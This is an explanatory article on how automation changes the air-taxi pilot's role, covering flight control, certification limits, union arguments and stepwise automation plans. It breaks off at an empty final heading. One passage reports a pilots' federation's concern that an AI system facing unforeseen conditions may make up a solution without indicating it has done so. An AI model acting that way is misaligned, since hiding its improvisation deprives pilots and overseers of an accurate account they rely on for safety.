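# The pilot's changing role in the safety of air taxis as automation advances

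## What an air taxi pilot does, and what automation takes over

An eVTOL aircraft is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Most designs carry two to five people, and developers intend them mainly for urban air mobility, meaning short passenger and cargo flights in and around cities. The Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026) dates the idea to 2016, when private companies proposed networks of small landing sites, or vertiports, for regions with crowded roads.

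Computers do much of the flying in all of these aircraft. Developers disagree about what that leaves for a person to do and whether that person needs to be on board. The American manufacturers Joby Aviation, Archer Aviation and Beta Technologies are seeking approval for aircraft with a single pilot. Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary, is seeking approval for a four-passenger aircraft with no pilot on board and a supervisor on the ground.

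Air taxi designs fall into three groups. Multirotors look like large drones and have no wing. Winged multirotors add a wing that provides lift in forward flight. Vectored-thrust aircraft tilt their rotors, ducts or entire wings, so that the same propellers first lift the aircraft and then pull it forward. US rules class the winged designs as "powered lift". The FAA (2024), the US aviation regulator, describes Archer's Midnight in its certification criteria as working as a rotorcraft for takeoff and landing and as an airplane in cruise. The change from one to the other, called transition, is the main reason these aircraft need computers in the control system.

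### The transition between hover and wing-borne flight

In a hover the rotors carry the whole weight. In cruise the wing carries it. In between they share it, and the shares change with speed. For level flight the upward thrust of the rotors, T, and the lift of the wing, L, must together equal the weight, W:

T + L = W, where L = ½ρV²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the wing area, and C a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the airflow. Because lift grows with the square of speed, the wing takes up the load unevenly as the aircraft accelerates. Suppose the wing can hold the aircraft up alone at 100 knots. At the same angle, it supplies a quarter of the lift needed at 50 knots and about half at 70. A pilot flying by hand would have to reduce rotor thrust at the same rate as the wing takes up the load, because the aircraft sinks if thrust comes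 off too early and rises if it comes off too late. On the approach the sequence is reversed, close to buildings and often in gusty air.

How the aircraft steers also changes during the same seconds. A hovering multirotor tilts and turns because some rotors push harder than others. In cruise, movable surfaces on the wing and tail steer the aircraft, but they have almost no effect until air flows over them fast enough.

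Helicopter pilots manage vertical flight with two main hand controls: the collective, which changes the lift of all the rotor blades together, and the cyclic, which tilts the lift in the direction the pilot wants to go. Some eVTOL aircraft lack one or both, as Shish points out in *eVTOL Aircraft and Automation*, a NASA briefing, and this may restrict what they can do at low speed. In aircraft with separate propellers for lift and for cruise, upward and forward thrust are independent, so many combinations of settings produce the same flight path. In NASA's simulated version, the automation chooses among them, using the extra freedom to set the aircraft's pitch.

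### From the pilot's command to the rotors

Most developers have settled on indirect flight control, in which the pilot commands a motion and computers work out what each rotor and surface should do. The chain in Shish's briefing runs roughly as follows, here with a pilot who wants to climb:

1. The pilot moves a stick. The command system reads the movement as a request for a motion, such as a climb of 500 feet per minute, and not as a position for any particular surface.
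2. Envelope protection checks the request against the range of speeds, angles and loads in which the aircraft can fly safely. If only 300 feet per minute is safe at that moment, it passes on 300.
3. The control system compares the permitted motion with what the sensors measure and computes a correction.
4. The flight control computers divide the correction among the rotors and surfaces, relying on the rotors at low speed and on the surfaces at high speed. The sensors measure the result, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

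Computerized flight controls are attractive because the pilot's stick does the same thing in hover, transition and cruise. If a motor stops, the computers can shift its work to the other motors while the pilot keeps the stick in the same position.

This automation makes the pilot dependent on the computers. In *Safety Objectives for Powered-Lift Certification Level 2* (2025), a proposal from Brazil's civil aviation regulator, ANAC expects a benefit in normal flight and in most failures, because the automation smooths out disturbances and leaves the pilot with less to do. In some extreme cases, however, the lack of a direct connection may keep a pilot from saving the aircraft, and safety assessments usually count such failures as catastrophic from the start. ANAC judges the net effect positive, reasoning that human error, poor judgment, weather and operational problems cause far more accidents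 than system failures do. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on accident data from conventional airplanes and helicopters, and ANAC makes the conclusion conditional on developers getting the protective features right.

Shish notes that regulators have approved airplanes with indirect flight control only under special conditions, and that the existing methods for showing compliance do not suit such control. NASA therefore developed 11 candidate test maneuvers, including a precision hover, and tried them out in three motion-simulator experiments.

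### The pilot's tasks and the human's possible roles

Keeping the aircraft steady is only one of a pilot's safety tasks, and it is the one that indirect flight control mostly absorbs. The full list is longer:

- controlling the aircraft
- navigating
- avoiding other traffic and obstacles
- talking to air traffic controllers
- managing failures
- deciding whether to divert to another landing site
- looking after the passengers

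Automation can take over more of these tasks one at a time, and the person's role changes as it does. Sato, Politowicz and colleagues, in *Attentional Considerations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations*, distinguish three roles. A pilot who *controls* sets the goal and can also act on the flight controls, even if only through computers. One person can do this for one aircraft. An operator who *manages* assigns flight paths to highly automated aircraft but cannot steer them directly. Sato and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments on similar tasks that one person could manage about 10 to 15 aircraft. A person who *assists* supplies only goals, such as a list of deliveries to complete, and steps in when a critical system fails or a passenger has an emergency. In this third role, they make the automation responsible for safe operation. This describes the engineering, not the law, which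 gives final authority over a flight and responsibility for its safety to a person, the pilot in command.

Engineers also describe the person's position relative to the control loop, the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop makes or approves each key action, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. Shish divides the range into eight levels. At the lowest, a pilot steers each axis with some help from stabilization; at the highest, the aircraft needs no provision for real-time human intervention. In the strict sense, autonomy means automation that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, and much of what companies sell as autonomy does not meet that definition.

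The hypothetical flight below illustrates the differences. It takes ten minutes, from a downtown rooftop to an airport, and includes a stopped motor and a blocked landing pad. Developers divide the work somewhat differently, so the entries are typical and don't describe any one aircraft.

| Minute | Task | Pilot with automated stabilization | Pilot monitoring an automated flight | Ground supervisor, no pilot on board |
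|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Passengers | Pilot briefs them and checks belts | Pilot briefs them and checks belts | Vertiport staff check belts; supervisor is available by intercom |
| 1 | Controllers | Pilot asks for clearance by radio | Pilot asks for clearance by radio | Supervisor asks for clearance from the ground |
| 2 | Control in climb and transition | Pilot commands climb and speed; computers set the rotors | Automation flies; pilot watches | Automation flies; supervisor sees the status on a display |
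| 3 | Navigation | Pilot steers along the route | Automation follows the route; pilot checks it | Automation follows a route the supervisor approved |
| 5 | Traffic: a helicopter crosses | Pilot looks for it and turns | Automation warns and turns; pilot can override | Automation turns; supervisor may have no time to object |
| 6 | Failure: a motor stops | Computers rebalance the rotors; pilot decides whether to go on | Computers rebalance; pilot picks among options | Computers rebalance and start a preplanned response; supervisor can change it |
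| 8 | Diversion: the pad is blocked | Pilot chooses another pad and flies there | Pilot chooses another pad; automation flies there | Automation proposes another pad; supervisor approves it or picks one |

A motor failure plays out almost the same way at first in all three arrangements, because the computers respond before anyone could. The arrangements differ more when the landing pad is blocked. The aircraft is working, but its battery is running down, and the right response depends on the wind, which other pads are free and what controllers will permit. A pilot on board can look out of the window. A supervisor has to use displays to build the same situation awareness, which means understanding what the aircraft and its surroundings are doing and what comes next. The supervisor also has to act through the command link, the radio or network connection to the aircraft. If the link drops at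 minute eight, the aircraft must choose a pad by itself.

When everything else has failed, pilots of conventional aircraft can still pick the least bad place to come down. ANAC suggests that this helps explain why, in the accidents it reviewed, deaths on the ground were only about 2% of deaths on board. An airplane can glide, and a helicopter can autorotate, descending on rotor blades that the passing air keeps spinning. Powered-lift aircraft are less able to do either, so regulators require manufacturers to demonstrate controlled emergency landings.

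### How rare a catastrophic failure must be

Before an air taxi can enter ordinary passenger service, its maker needs a type certificate, which confirms that the regulator has found the design meets the safety rules. The regulator then issues a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service, certifying a new type takes five to nine years.

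Part of that work is showing that the worse a failure would be, the less often it will happen. A catastrophic failure is one that would be expected to cause deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European eVTOL rules allow a minor failure about once in a thousand flight hours and, in the stricter of two categories, a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion.

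Press accounts often extend the billion-hour figure to everything that flies. New Atlas' *FAA greenlights eVTOL aircraft operations across the USA*, for example, applies it to all commercial aircraft under the FAA. The regulators' own figures, most of which ANAC compiled for its proposal, vary with the aircraft:

| Aircraft | Regulator | Limit for each catastrophic failure, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
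| Large airliners | FAA | 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) |
| eVTOLs with paying passengers or over congested areas | EASA, the European Union's regulator | 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) |
| Powered-lift aircraft with two to six passengers, for hire | FAA, 2024 draft | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) |
| The same class of aircraft | ANAC, 2025 proposal | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) |
| Small airplanes and light helicopters | FAA | 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million, by weight |

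So an air taxi of Joby's size faces a limit ten times stricter in Europe than in the United States, and The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports few signs of compromise between the two agencies. The FAA's *Draft Policy Statement Regarding Safety Continuum for Powered-Lift* (2024) set out a graduated scale of certification levels, with stricter treatment for aircraft that carry passengers for hire. The Air Current reports that the final version, issued in 2026, has four levels that depend only on seats and weight. Both the draft limit and the report on Joby's aircraft predate the final version.

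These limits come from a short calculation. Take the fatal accident rate that seems acceptable, R. Multiply it by the share of accidents that system failures cause, s, and divide by the number of different catastrophic failures the design could suffer, N:

limit = R × s ÷ N

A NASA briefing shows that the inputs for airliners were one fatal accident per million hours, 10%, and 100 possible failures, which gives 10⁻⁹. For small single-engine airplanes flying on instruments, they were one per 10,000 hours, 10%, and 10 failures, which gives 10⁻⁶. For eVTOLs, ANAC used one per 100,000 hours, 10%, and 100 failures, which gives 10⁻⁸.

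The inputs are rough, so the calculation gives little more than an order of magnitude. ANAC found a fatal accident rate of two to five per million hours for comparable small commercial aircraft in Brazil and the United States. Using those rates in the formula would give a limit two to five times stricter than the one ANAC proposed. ANAC rounded the rate up because it thinks accidents with several deaths are probably more common in small aircraft than the average suggests. It also thinks an eVTOL will have fewer than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, which would loosen the limit.

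The limit applies to each failure separately, so it also differs from the chance of a crash, though the two are easily confused. An aircraft with 100 possible failures, each exactly at 10⁻⁸, would suffer a catastrophic system failure about once in a million hours. The calculation also assigns nine-tenths of fatal accidents to causes outside the systems, including the pilot's mistakes. The NASA briefing includes a similar complaint, that people have mistaken design targets for public safety targets.

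Probability limits suit parts that wear out or break. For design mistakes, such as an error in flight control software, regulators instead require a set level of rigor in development. Europe requires level A, the highest, and the FAA proposed level B in its draft. ANAC's comparison also includes guidance on remotely piloted aircraft from an international group of regulators. For airplanes without a pilot on board, that guidance sets limits ten times stricter than the FAA's for piloted airplanes of the same weight, but its limit for light helicopters is only 10⁻⁷.

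### Certification and trial flights as of December 2026

No eVTOL air taxi had an FAA type certificate on December 1, 2026, and nobody had bought a ticket for one that year, according to Aviation International News' *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). Uber's air taxi division had expected to begin service in 2023. Joby, which bought the division, aimed for 2024, and later targets slipped too.

Aircraft were nonetheless flying real routes in about a dozen states under the FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program. The program, which grew out of a June 2025 executive order, pairs state and local governments with companies to fly actual missions before type certification. The government chose eight projects in March 2026. Chris Rocheleau, the FAA's deputy administrator, told Reuters that the data would help inform certification (*US looks to speed air taxis, supersonic planes to market*).

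Much of this flying had little to do with air taxis. The first missions, in July, carried a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. The aircraft that made the trip, Beta's CX300, takes off from a runway, although the FAA (2026) announced a "major milestone in eVTOL technology use". In October, the FAA allowed flights with prospective customers aboard Beta's vertical-takeoff model, the A250. This was the first such permission for an eVTOL, according to Aviation Week's *Beta Details VTOL Progress Following FAA Market Survey Approval* (2026).

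The program's tests of autonomous flight were even further from a pilotless air taxi. Three manufacturers ran them, according to Aviation International News, and only Elroy Air used an eVTOL, a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft that flew in Louisiana with nobody on board. Joby sent an automated Cessna Caravan, a conventional airplane, across the country while an operator on the ground monitored it, and says the safety pilot on board made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing. Reliable Robotics flew another Caravan in Albuquerque with a remote pilot in California and a safety pilot in the cockpit. The FAA's 2024 rule on powered-lift pilots and operations gives pilotless designs no route into service either, because it does not cover them, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA issues final rule for pilot training and certification of powered-lift aircraft* notes.

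China's regulator has gone further, fully certifying two eVTOL aircraft, one from AutoFlight and one from EHang, according to the Congressional Research Service. EHang's EH216-S carries passengers with no pilot on board. It is a multirotor with no wing, so it does not make the transition between vertical and wing-borne flight that complicates the American designs.

Sources differ on whether the EH216-S is in commercial service. New Atlas wrote in March 2026 that EHang had flown commercial passenger operations since 2023. The company profile in EHang's August press release, *EH216-S Completes Central Asia’s First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (2026), also calls the aircraft "now commercially operated". EHang claims less in its more specific statements. In June, EHang (2026) described "routine commercial trial services" in Guangzhou and Hefei. In its second-quarter results, which Unmanned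 Airspace quotes, the company reported 17 months of "routine trial operations" at those sites and said the experience would support "future commercial operations". On the accompanying call, *EH Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management spoke of "internal trial operations" and gave a passenger satisfaction score of 4.94 out of 5.

The statements to investors deserve more weight than the boilerplate. According to them, the aircraft and two operators have all their certificates and have carried passengers on trial flights since about the spring of 2025, but ordinary commercial service has not begun. EHang also reports nearly 100,000 safe flights for the EH216 series, a total that does not separate flights with passengers from those without. Approvals for commercial passenger operations in some regions have slowed since late June 2026, according to the aviation website Avi-Go, so regular service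 may take a while longer.

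## The case for keeping a fully trained pilot on board

Pilots' unions are the main advocates of keeping a pilot on board. The largest, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), represents airline pilots in the United States and Canada. It campaigns with the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA). They write mostly about airliners, where they want at least two pilots in the cockpit at all times. They ask for less in air taxis, but their reasons for trusting a person in an emergency apply to both.

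### The argument from unforeseen hazards

Engineers can prepare automation only for situations they have thought of, and flights sometimes run into others. For example, smoke from a fire might drift over the only free landing pad while a police helicopter hovers beside it without broadcasting its position. The designers may have planned for each problem but not for both at once. According to ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, an AI system in such a situation may stop responding because it has reached the limits of the conditions it was built for, or it may make up a solution without indicating that it has done so. ECA and IFALPA argue that an experienced pilot can find answers outside the system's decision trees.

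The international rules of the air let the pilot in command depart from them when safety makes it absolutely necessary. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) concluded in May 2017 that an aircraft that allows no pilot intervention cannot share ordinary airspace, because no pilot could use that discretion. Newbery (2017), in *Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, forwarded IFALPA's paper to Hong Kong's legislature on behalf of the city's airline pilots.

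The unions also claim that people currently do most of the rescuing. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), a white paper against smaller airline crews, describes several cases. In 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and cut the hydraulic lines to the control surfaces. The crew learned to steer with the thrust of the two remaining engines. In the crash landing, 112 people died and 184 survived. In 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of birds just after takeoff and lost all thrust. The captain judged that he could not reach an airfield and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

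Of these two rescues, the Hudson landing is the better precedent for air taxis. A pilot over a city with a failing battery would face much the same choice of where to land, which takes eyesight and judgment. The United crew could control each engine directly, but under indirect flight control, a pilot could not improvise with individual motors unless the designers had provided a way to do it.

People who are not campaigning for the claim also support it. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (2025), Neogi, Graydon and colleagues call humans the predominant source of resilience, meaning a system's ability to keep working in conditions that nobody fully defined in advance. Pilots have often provided this resilience when no checklist covered the failure. Four of the five authors work at NASA, and the fifth is a retired certification specialist.

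The unions also want the pilot to be on board rather than on the ground. ALPA argues that a pilot on the ground would have no feel for how the aircraft is flying and would depend on a command link that can lag, degrade or come under attack. IFALPA argued more generally in a 2017 paper that a person who is not on board will struggle to gain enough situation awareness to use the human strengths that justify having a person at all.

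Vibration sensors, smoke detectors and cameras that see in the dark can substitute for a pilot's senses when designers know which signals they need. A pilot's advantage is greatest for signals nobody thought to measure, such as an odd smell or a passenger's remark about a noise under the floor. It is not known how often such signals determine the outcome of a flight.

A pilot on board also faces the same risks as the passengers, which is a strong personal reason to refuse a doubtful flight. The unions put more weight on duty. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* calls the airline pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport, someone with the authority and independence to put safety ahead of commercial pressure. A supervisor on the ground could in principle have the same authority, so this part of the case depends more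 on how companies and regulators define the job than on where the person sits.

Nobody systematically counts the crashes that pilots prevent, although accident investigators count the ones they cause. ALPA points out that no safety reporting system records how often pilots step in to correct automation, because pilots treat it as routine. Neogi and colleagues also find limited data on how people succeed, and say the systematic study of it is only beginning. ANAC's case for computerized controls relies partly on accident counts, which leave out the crashes that pilots prevent.

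The unions conclude that removing the pilot takes away what IFALPA calls a "final barrier to accidents" before anyone knows how many accidents it prevents. This is a sound argument for caution, particularly for aircraft built without a cockpit, because a company that turned out to be wrong could not easily put the pilot back. But it does not show that pilots prevent many accidents. Nobody has counted how often they do, so the number might be small, and pilots also cause some of the emergencies from which they recover.

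### Two pilots in airliners

The three organizations launched their campaign, Safety Starts with 2, in June 2023. Its immediate target was extended minimum crew operations, a concept in which one pilot of a long-haul airliner rests during cruise while the other flies alone. Airbus had promoted the concept, and the European regulator, EASA, was studying it. The unions see it as a step toward airliners with a single pilot for the whole flight.

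The unions argue that two pilots can catch each other's mistakes, share the work when something breaks, take over if one falls ill, and better deal with an attacker. ALPA also cites a study by NASA and the FAA in which pilots who handled emergencies alone recovered safely, but flew worse than two-person crews and rated the workload and safety as unacceptable. The unions don't think software would make up for the loss of a pilot. The European Cockpit Association supports using AI in large airliners to assist two pilots but opposes using it to replace one of them.

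The campaign has had considerable success. Francis (2025) reports in the ALPA article *RCO Update* that 190 members of the US House of Representatives signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard. In the Senate, according to ALPA (2025), a bipartisan group asked the FAA to oppose the European concept and defend a minimum of two pilots internationally. EASA concluded in its own risk assessment, finished in May 2025, that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", and then shifted part of its rulemaking toward "smart cockpits". ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, said that talk of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026 had come to nothing.

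Unions sometimes overstate EASA's conclusion. EASA found that equal safety had not been demonstrated, which is different from finding that safety would be lower. Much of the case made for airliners is also largely irrelevant to air taxis. Cross-checking and a backup for a sick pilot are benefits of having a second pilot, and an air taxi with one pilot already lacks them. The risk of illness also gives some support to the opposing case. If the only pilot on board collapses, the passengers need an aircraft that can land by itself or with help from the ground, and a company that has built one will ask why it still needs the pilot.

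### What the unions ask of air taxis

In the section of its white paper on air taxis and delivery drones, ALPA expects eVTOL aircraft to begin service with one pilot and does not ask for a second. It worries that airlines and large manufacturers, which have invested in air taxi companies, might later carry the technology over to airliners, once passengers are used to seeing one pilot or none.

ALPA stresses the differences between airlines and air taxis. US airlines operate under Part 121, which requires two pilots. Air taxis would generally come under Part 135, which covers smaller operations and can allow one. ALPA describes Part 121 as having the highest safety standard and the lowest tolerance for risk, and argues that practices accepted under Part 135 should not carry over to it. This argument protects the two-pilot rule in airliners, but it treats a lower standard as appropriate for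 air taxi passengers.

IFALPA is less accommodating. Its *Introduction of Emerging Technology Aircraft in Civil Airspace* (2025) calls for eVTOL aircraft, among other newcomers, to achieve "the same or a higher level of safety" as existing aviation, but sets no condition about who flies them or from where. In the 2017 paper that Newbery forwarded, IFALPA accepts remotely piloted aircraft in principle but does not believe that aircraft without a pilot on board can perform anything as complex as air transport with equivalent safety. Together, the two papers would rule out pilotless air taxis for now. However, IFALPA made the 2017 judgment well before EHang's trial flights with passengers and offers no measurements to support it.

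ALPA's most concrete demand is for a second set of controls. When the FAA proposed rules for powered-lift pilots in 2023, developers objected that training would require aircraft with two sets, while many of their designs had only one, which saves weight and leaves room for another passenger. Archer called it "unrealistic" to expect dual-control versions. FlightGlobal reported that ALPA told the FAA it would oppose any operation of a single-control aircraft, because an instructor or second pilot could not intervene immediately. This demand does not extend to having a second pilot on every flight.

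The union also backed the FAA's proposed energy reserves of 30 minutes in visual conditions and 45 minutes on instruments. It conceded that batteries then typically limited flights to 15 to 45 minutes. With the reserve set aside, an aircraft that could fly for 45 minutes would have had 15 minutes for a trip in good weather, and many aircraft could not have carried passengers at all.

ALPA's third request was for training tailored to each model. In *eVTOL Aircraft Pilot Training, Certification, and Integration in the NAS*, Brown and Lisak presented the union's view that designs vary too much for a general license and that pilots need a separate type rating for each one. The FAA's *Integration of Powered-Lift* (2024) requires a type rating for every model, as ALPA wanted, but largely goes against the union on dual controls by allowing several ways to train pilots on single-control aircraft.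 In one of these, pilots can receive all their instruction in an approved simulator and then fly the real aircraft solo.

Some of the unions' general principles are hard to apply to air taxis. IFALPA insists in *Crew Awareness of & Authority Over Systems Affecting Flight Path & Energy* (2025) that pilots must be able to override or disengage automated systems instantly. That is workable for automation that selects a route or a speed, but applying it to the flight control computers would exclude most eVTOL designs, including those with a pilot, because nobody can fly them with the computers switched off.

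### Whether full autonomy should be the goal

Air taxi companies often describe the pilot as temporary, an assumption that Neogi and colleagues question. They consider it premature to say that the path to increasingly autonomous aviation has been charted, and they distinguish two goals it might have. One is to find the division of work between people and machines that gives the most safety and resilience. The other assumes that full autonomy is the end state. Choosing the second goal would require researchers to prove that machines can take responsibility for safety in complex situations that nobody has specified.

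The reasoning of Neogi and colleagues gives the unions' case some technical support. Researchers know little about how people rescue flights, so engineers have little to guide them in building the same ability into a machine. Neogi and colleagues therefore expect eVTOL aircraft to rely on people for resilience for the foreseeable future. They also object to assigning each task to whichever does it better, the pilot or the machine, because tasks depend on one another. A task that the machine does well may also keep the pilot informed enough to help later.

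Current safety methods also rely on the pilot. For each possible failure, analysts record how they expect the crew to respond. Without a crew on board, something else has to provide each of those responses.

But Neogi and colleagues also describe limits on what a pilot can do. If the system that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails catastrophically, they find it unclear what, "if anything", the pilot could do to recover. To help, pilots need enough time, enough awareness of the situation and well-practised skills, and automation can erode all three. The researchers also don't say that the person must be on board, and some of the research they review concerns remote operators. Their paper supports keeping people responsible for the unexpected more strongly than it supports keeping them in the cockpit.

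### Jobs and costs

Unions exist to protect their members' work, so critics can fairly ask how far that explains the unions' position. Some of the campaign's own material gives them reason to ask. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which has joined the campaign, calls smaller crews "the leading edge of automation-driven de-staffing across aviation" in *Safety Starts With 2* and warns that cabin crew, ground staff and controllers could be next. The European Cockpit Association and IFALPA also want collective compensation for aviation workers whose data helps to build AI systems.

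The unions mostly reply by pointing to the other side's financial interests. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper by IFALPA, ITF and the controllers' federation IFATCA for the International Civil Aviation Organization, argues that the concept solves no safety problem and is rooted in cutting labor costs. ALPA makes a similar point about air taxis, where companies have estimated that removing the pilot would save up to 23% of total costs. Both sides have money at stake, so their safety claims have to be judged on evidence.

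IFALPA's treatment of remote pilots is a better answer to the charge that it only wants to protect cockpit jobs. IFALPA (2019) encouraged its member associations to admit remote pilots and called for them to have working conditions equal to those of other pilots. Its *Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS)* still supports including them in the profession. A body concerned only with cockpit jobs would have less reason to take these positions. Self-interest could still play a part, however, because remote pilots can also pay dues, and the greatest threat to employment is having one person supervise many aircraft.

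### What would change the unions' minds

The unions give two different answers on whether they could ever accept smaller crews on airliners. Francis writes that ALPA will oppose any concept that moves toward smaller crews "without fully resolving safety, security, certification, and accountability gaps", which implies that resolving them could change its view, but the same article ends with a promise to oppose such concepts in all forms and under any name. IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA ask for proof of increased safety but doubt that the risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. They also say it is unclear how anyone could collect or validate data on the effects of long periods alone in the cockpit. Neither statement gives an accident rate or a number of flight hours that would satisfy the unions.

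The test for air taxis is easier to meet, at least in principle. IFALPA asks that they be at least as safe as existing aircraft, and a long enough record of flights could show that. Its 2017 objection to autonomous aircraft begins with the word "currently", which also leaves room for new evidence. In their joint paper on AI, ECA and IFALPA leave much less room for it. They hold that AI should only offer options, that the pilot should choose among them, and that a human should always have the final say. An aircraft that chose its own landing pad after losing its command link would break that rule, however good its safety record.

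## The case for one pilot on board, with automation added in steps

Joby, Archer and Beta agree with the unions that the first air taxis should have a pilot on board. But in June 2024 Joby bought the autonomy division of Xwing, a company that had automated a small cargo airplane. FlightGlobal quoted Joby's founder, JoeBen Bevirt, as saying that the aircraft then in certification would have "a fully qualified pilot on board" and that a future generation would be autonomous.

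Engineers at Aerofugia, a Chinese eVTOL manufacturer, argue for a similar path in *The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* (2026). They look 3 to 10 years ahead and call for a gradual move toward full autonomy that begins with a pilot and automation working together. Aerofugia's AE200 has cockpit controls for a pilot, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

### Reasons to start with a pilot

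Existing rules assume that a pilot is on board. Part 23, the US design rules for smaller airplanes, sets requirements in terms of what a "pilot" or "flightcrew" must be able to do. *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements* (Cook, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) describes how people from Joby, Reliable Robotics, Wisk, NASA and other organizations worked out what those words should mean when no pilot is on board. A company that begins with a pilot on board can put off most of that work, but this doesn't show that a piloted aircraft is safer. The Aerofugia engineers themselves read the current rules as requiring an identifiable pilot in command, who could be on the ground.

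Automation can also prevent some accidents while a pilot is still on board. Reliable Robotics, which is automating the same type of cargo airplane as Xwing, expects its autopilot to reduce loss of control and controlled flight into terrain, two of the most common kinds of fatal accident. In the second kind, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often in darkness or cloud. Both usually involve errors in handling or navigation, which computers are good at avoiding. No operator has yet used the system in regular service, so the benefit is still a prediction.

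In the meantime, the pilot can cover gaps in what the sensors detect. The Aerofugia engineers note that fog scatters lidar's laser pulses, sudden changes of light disrupt cameras, and buildings reflect radar. Adding sensors makes the aircraft heavier and shortens its range. Combining several sensors reduces random errors, but it can't recover an object that none of them detected. With a pilot looking out of the window, a manufacturer could start with lighter and cheaper equipment. A pilot may recognize a thin cable or a drifting balloon that the software can't identify. The argument is weaker for fog, which also blocks the pilot's view.

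To see how often unpredictable traffic might matter, the engineers ran 10,000 simulations of an eVTOL aircraft descending near an uncontrolled drone. In 18 runs, the two came within 10 meters, which counted as a collision. The closest distance was most often 100 to 200 meters, near enough that a pilot or an automated system would have to track the drone and decide whether to turn. The simulated aircraft had neither a pilot nor an avoidance system reacting to the drone, so it followed its planned descent. The result supports the need to monitor nearby traffic, but it does not show whether a person would do that better than software.

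False alarms are another reason to keep a pilot. The engineers imagine a city with 500 air taxis, each making 20 flights of 15 minutes a day. If the sensors reported a nonexistent obstacle in 0.01% of flight minutes (an illustrative rate), the fleet would have about 15 false alarms a day. A car can brake for a nonexistent obstacle at little risk, but an aircraft about to land might swerve. A pilot who sees that the way is clear can prevent this.

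Finally, flights with a pilot on board can show how often pilots have to help the automation, and a company can hand over each further task when the record supports it. According to NBAA, the US business aviation association, Reliable plans to use its early operating experience in certifying full remote piloting. A careful record of pilots' interventions would also begin to fill the gap in the data that ALPA complains about. But in the plans they have described, Joby and Reliable give the order of the steps but not the number of flights, or rate of interventions, that would justify moving from one to the next.

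Cost and public opinion also favor a gradual start. Aerofugia's engineers expect a piloted fleet to need less investment in sensors, computing and city-wide communications before it can begin service. They concede that pilots' salaries and training could eventually cost more than that equipment, especially in a large fleet. They also cite a 2017 survey by the bank UBS in which only 17% of respondents were willing to fly in an aircraft without a pilot. That survey is nine years old, and few respondents could have seen an air taxi fly when they answered it.

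### From stabilization to a pilot on the ground

The first step is the stabilization and envelope protection that indirect flight control already provides. According to Military Aerospace's *Joby Aviation completes first eVTOL flight between U.S. airports* (2025), a Joby pilot flew between the Marina and Monterey airports in California in August 2025, taking off vertically, transitioning to wing-borne flight and landing vertically. Archer had not yet completed a piloted transition in early November 2026. Both companies have postponed their first US passenger flights to 2027, according to AVweb's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*. Joby Aviation (2025) told investors that its first air taxi would launch with a fully qualified commercial pilot, so easier controls will not lower its hiring standard at first.

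Automated approach and landing come next, including the transition back to a hover. The pilot would watch and could break off the approach. Once automation can also taxi, take off and follow the route, the pilot's job is to monitor the whole flight. After that, the pilot can move to the ground.

Reliable Robotics has the most detailed public plan for the later steps, although it concerns a cargo airplane. The company is fitting its system to the Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. Because the FAA certified the Caravan long ago, the company needs only supplemental type certificates, which approve changes to an existing design. Reliable Robotics is seeking two, according to Aerospace Testing International.

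The first certificate would cover an autopilot that stays on from taxi to landing. Reliable's chief executive, Robert Rose, explains in Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA* that a licensed pilot would sit in the cockpit and program the flight but would not touch the flight controls. The second certificate would let the pilot work from a control center by adding better detect-and-avoid equipment, which finds other aircraft and steers clear of them, and a way to handle the loss of the command link. These additions replace an onboard pilot's eyes and a connection to the controls that no radio failure can cut.

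Reliable has built its command link around two satellite networks, Iridium in low orbit and Viasat in a much higher one, with ground radio for busy areas around airports. *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System* (Oxford, 2026) reports that the remote pilot would remain responsible for the aircraft's safety and would answer air traffic controllers. Moving the pilot to the ground therefore saves little labor unless one person can supervise several aircraft.

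Reliable flew a Caravan with nobody on board in 2023. The flight lasted about 12 minutes including taxiing, with a remote pilot 50 miles away, observers on the ground and four FAA inspectors present, according to Aviation Week. But a safety pilot was on board again for the October 2026 demonstration in Albuquerque. Reliable has kept a person in the aircraft for much of its testing because a pilot can help after an engine failure, a bird strike, a communications failure or something nobody anticipated, according to Aviation International News (2024). Designing the system to handle such events is harder than automating a normal flight.

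The timetable has also slipped. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026), the first certificate was still 18 to 24 months away in October 2026, and flights without a pilot on board were at least three years away by Rose's estimate. Rose had given the same 18 to 24 months when the FAA approved the certification plan. Reliable Robotics is retrofitting a familiar airplane that uses ordinary runways. An eVTOL manufacturer would have to take the same steps with a new kind of aircraft, so three years looks optimistic for a passenger air taxi.

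### Joby's coast-to-coast flight

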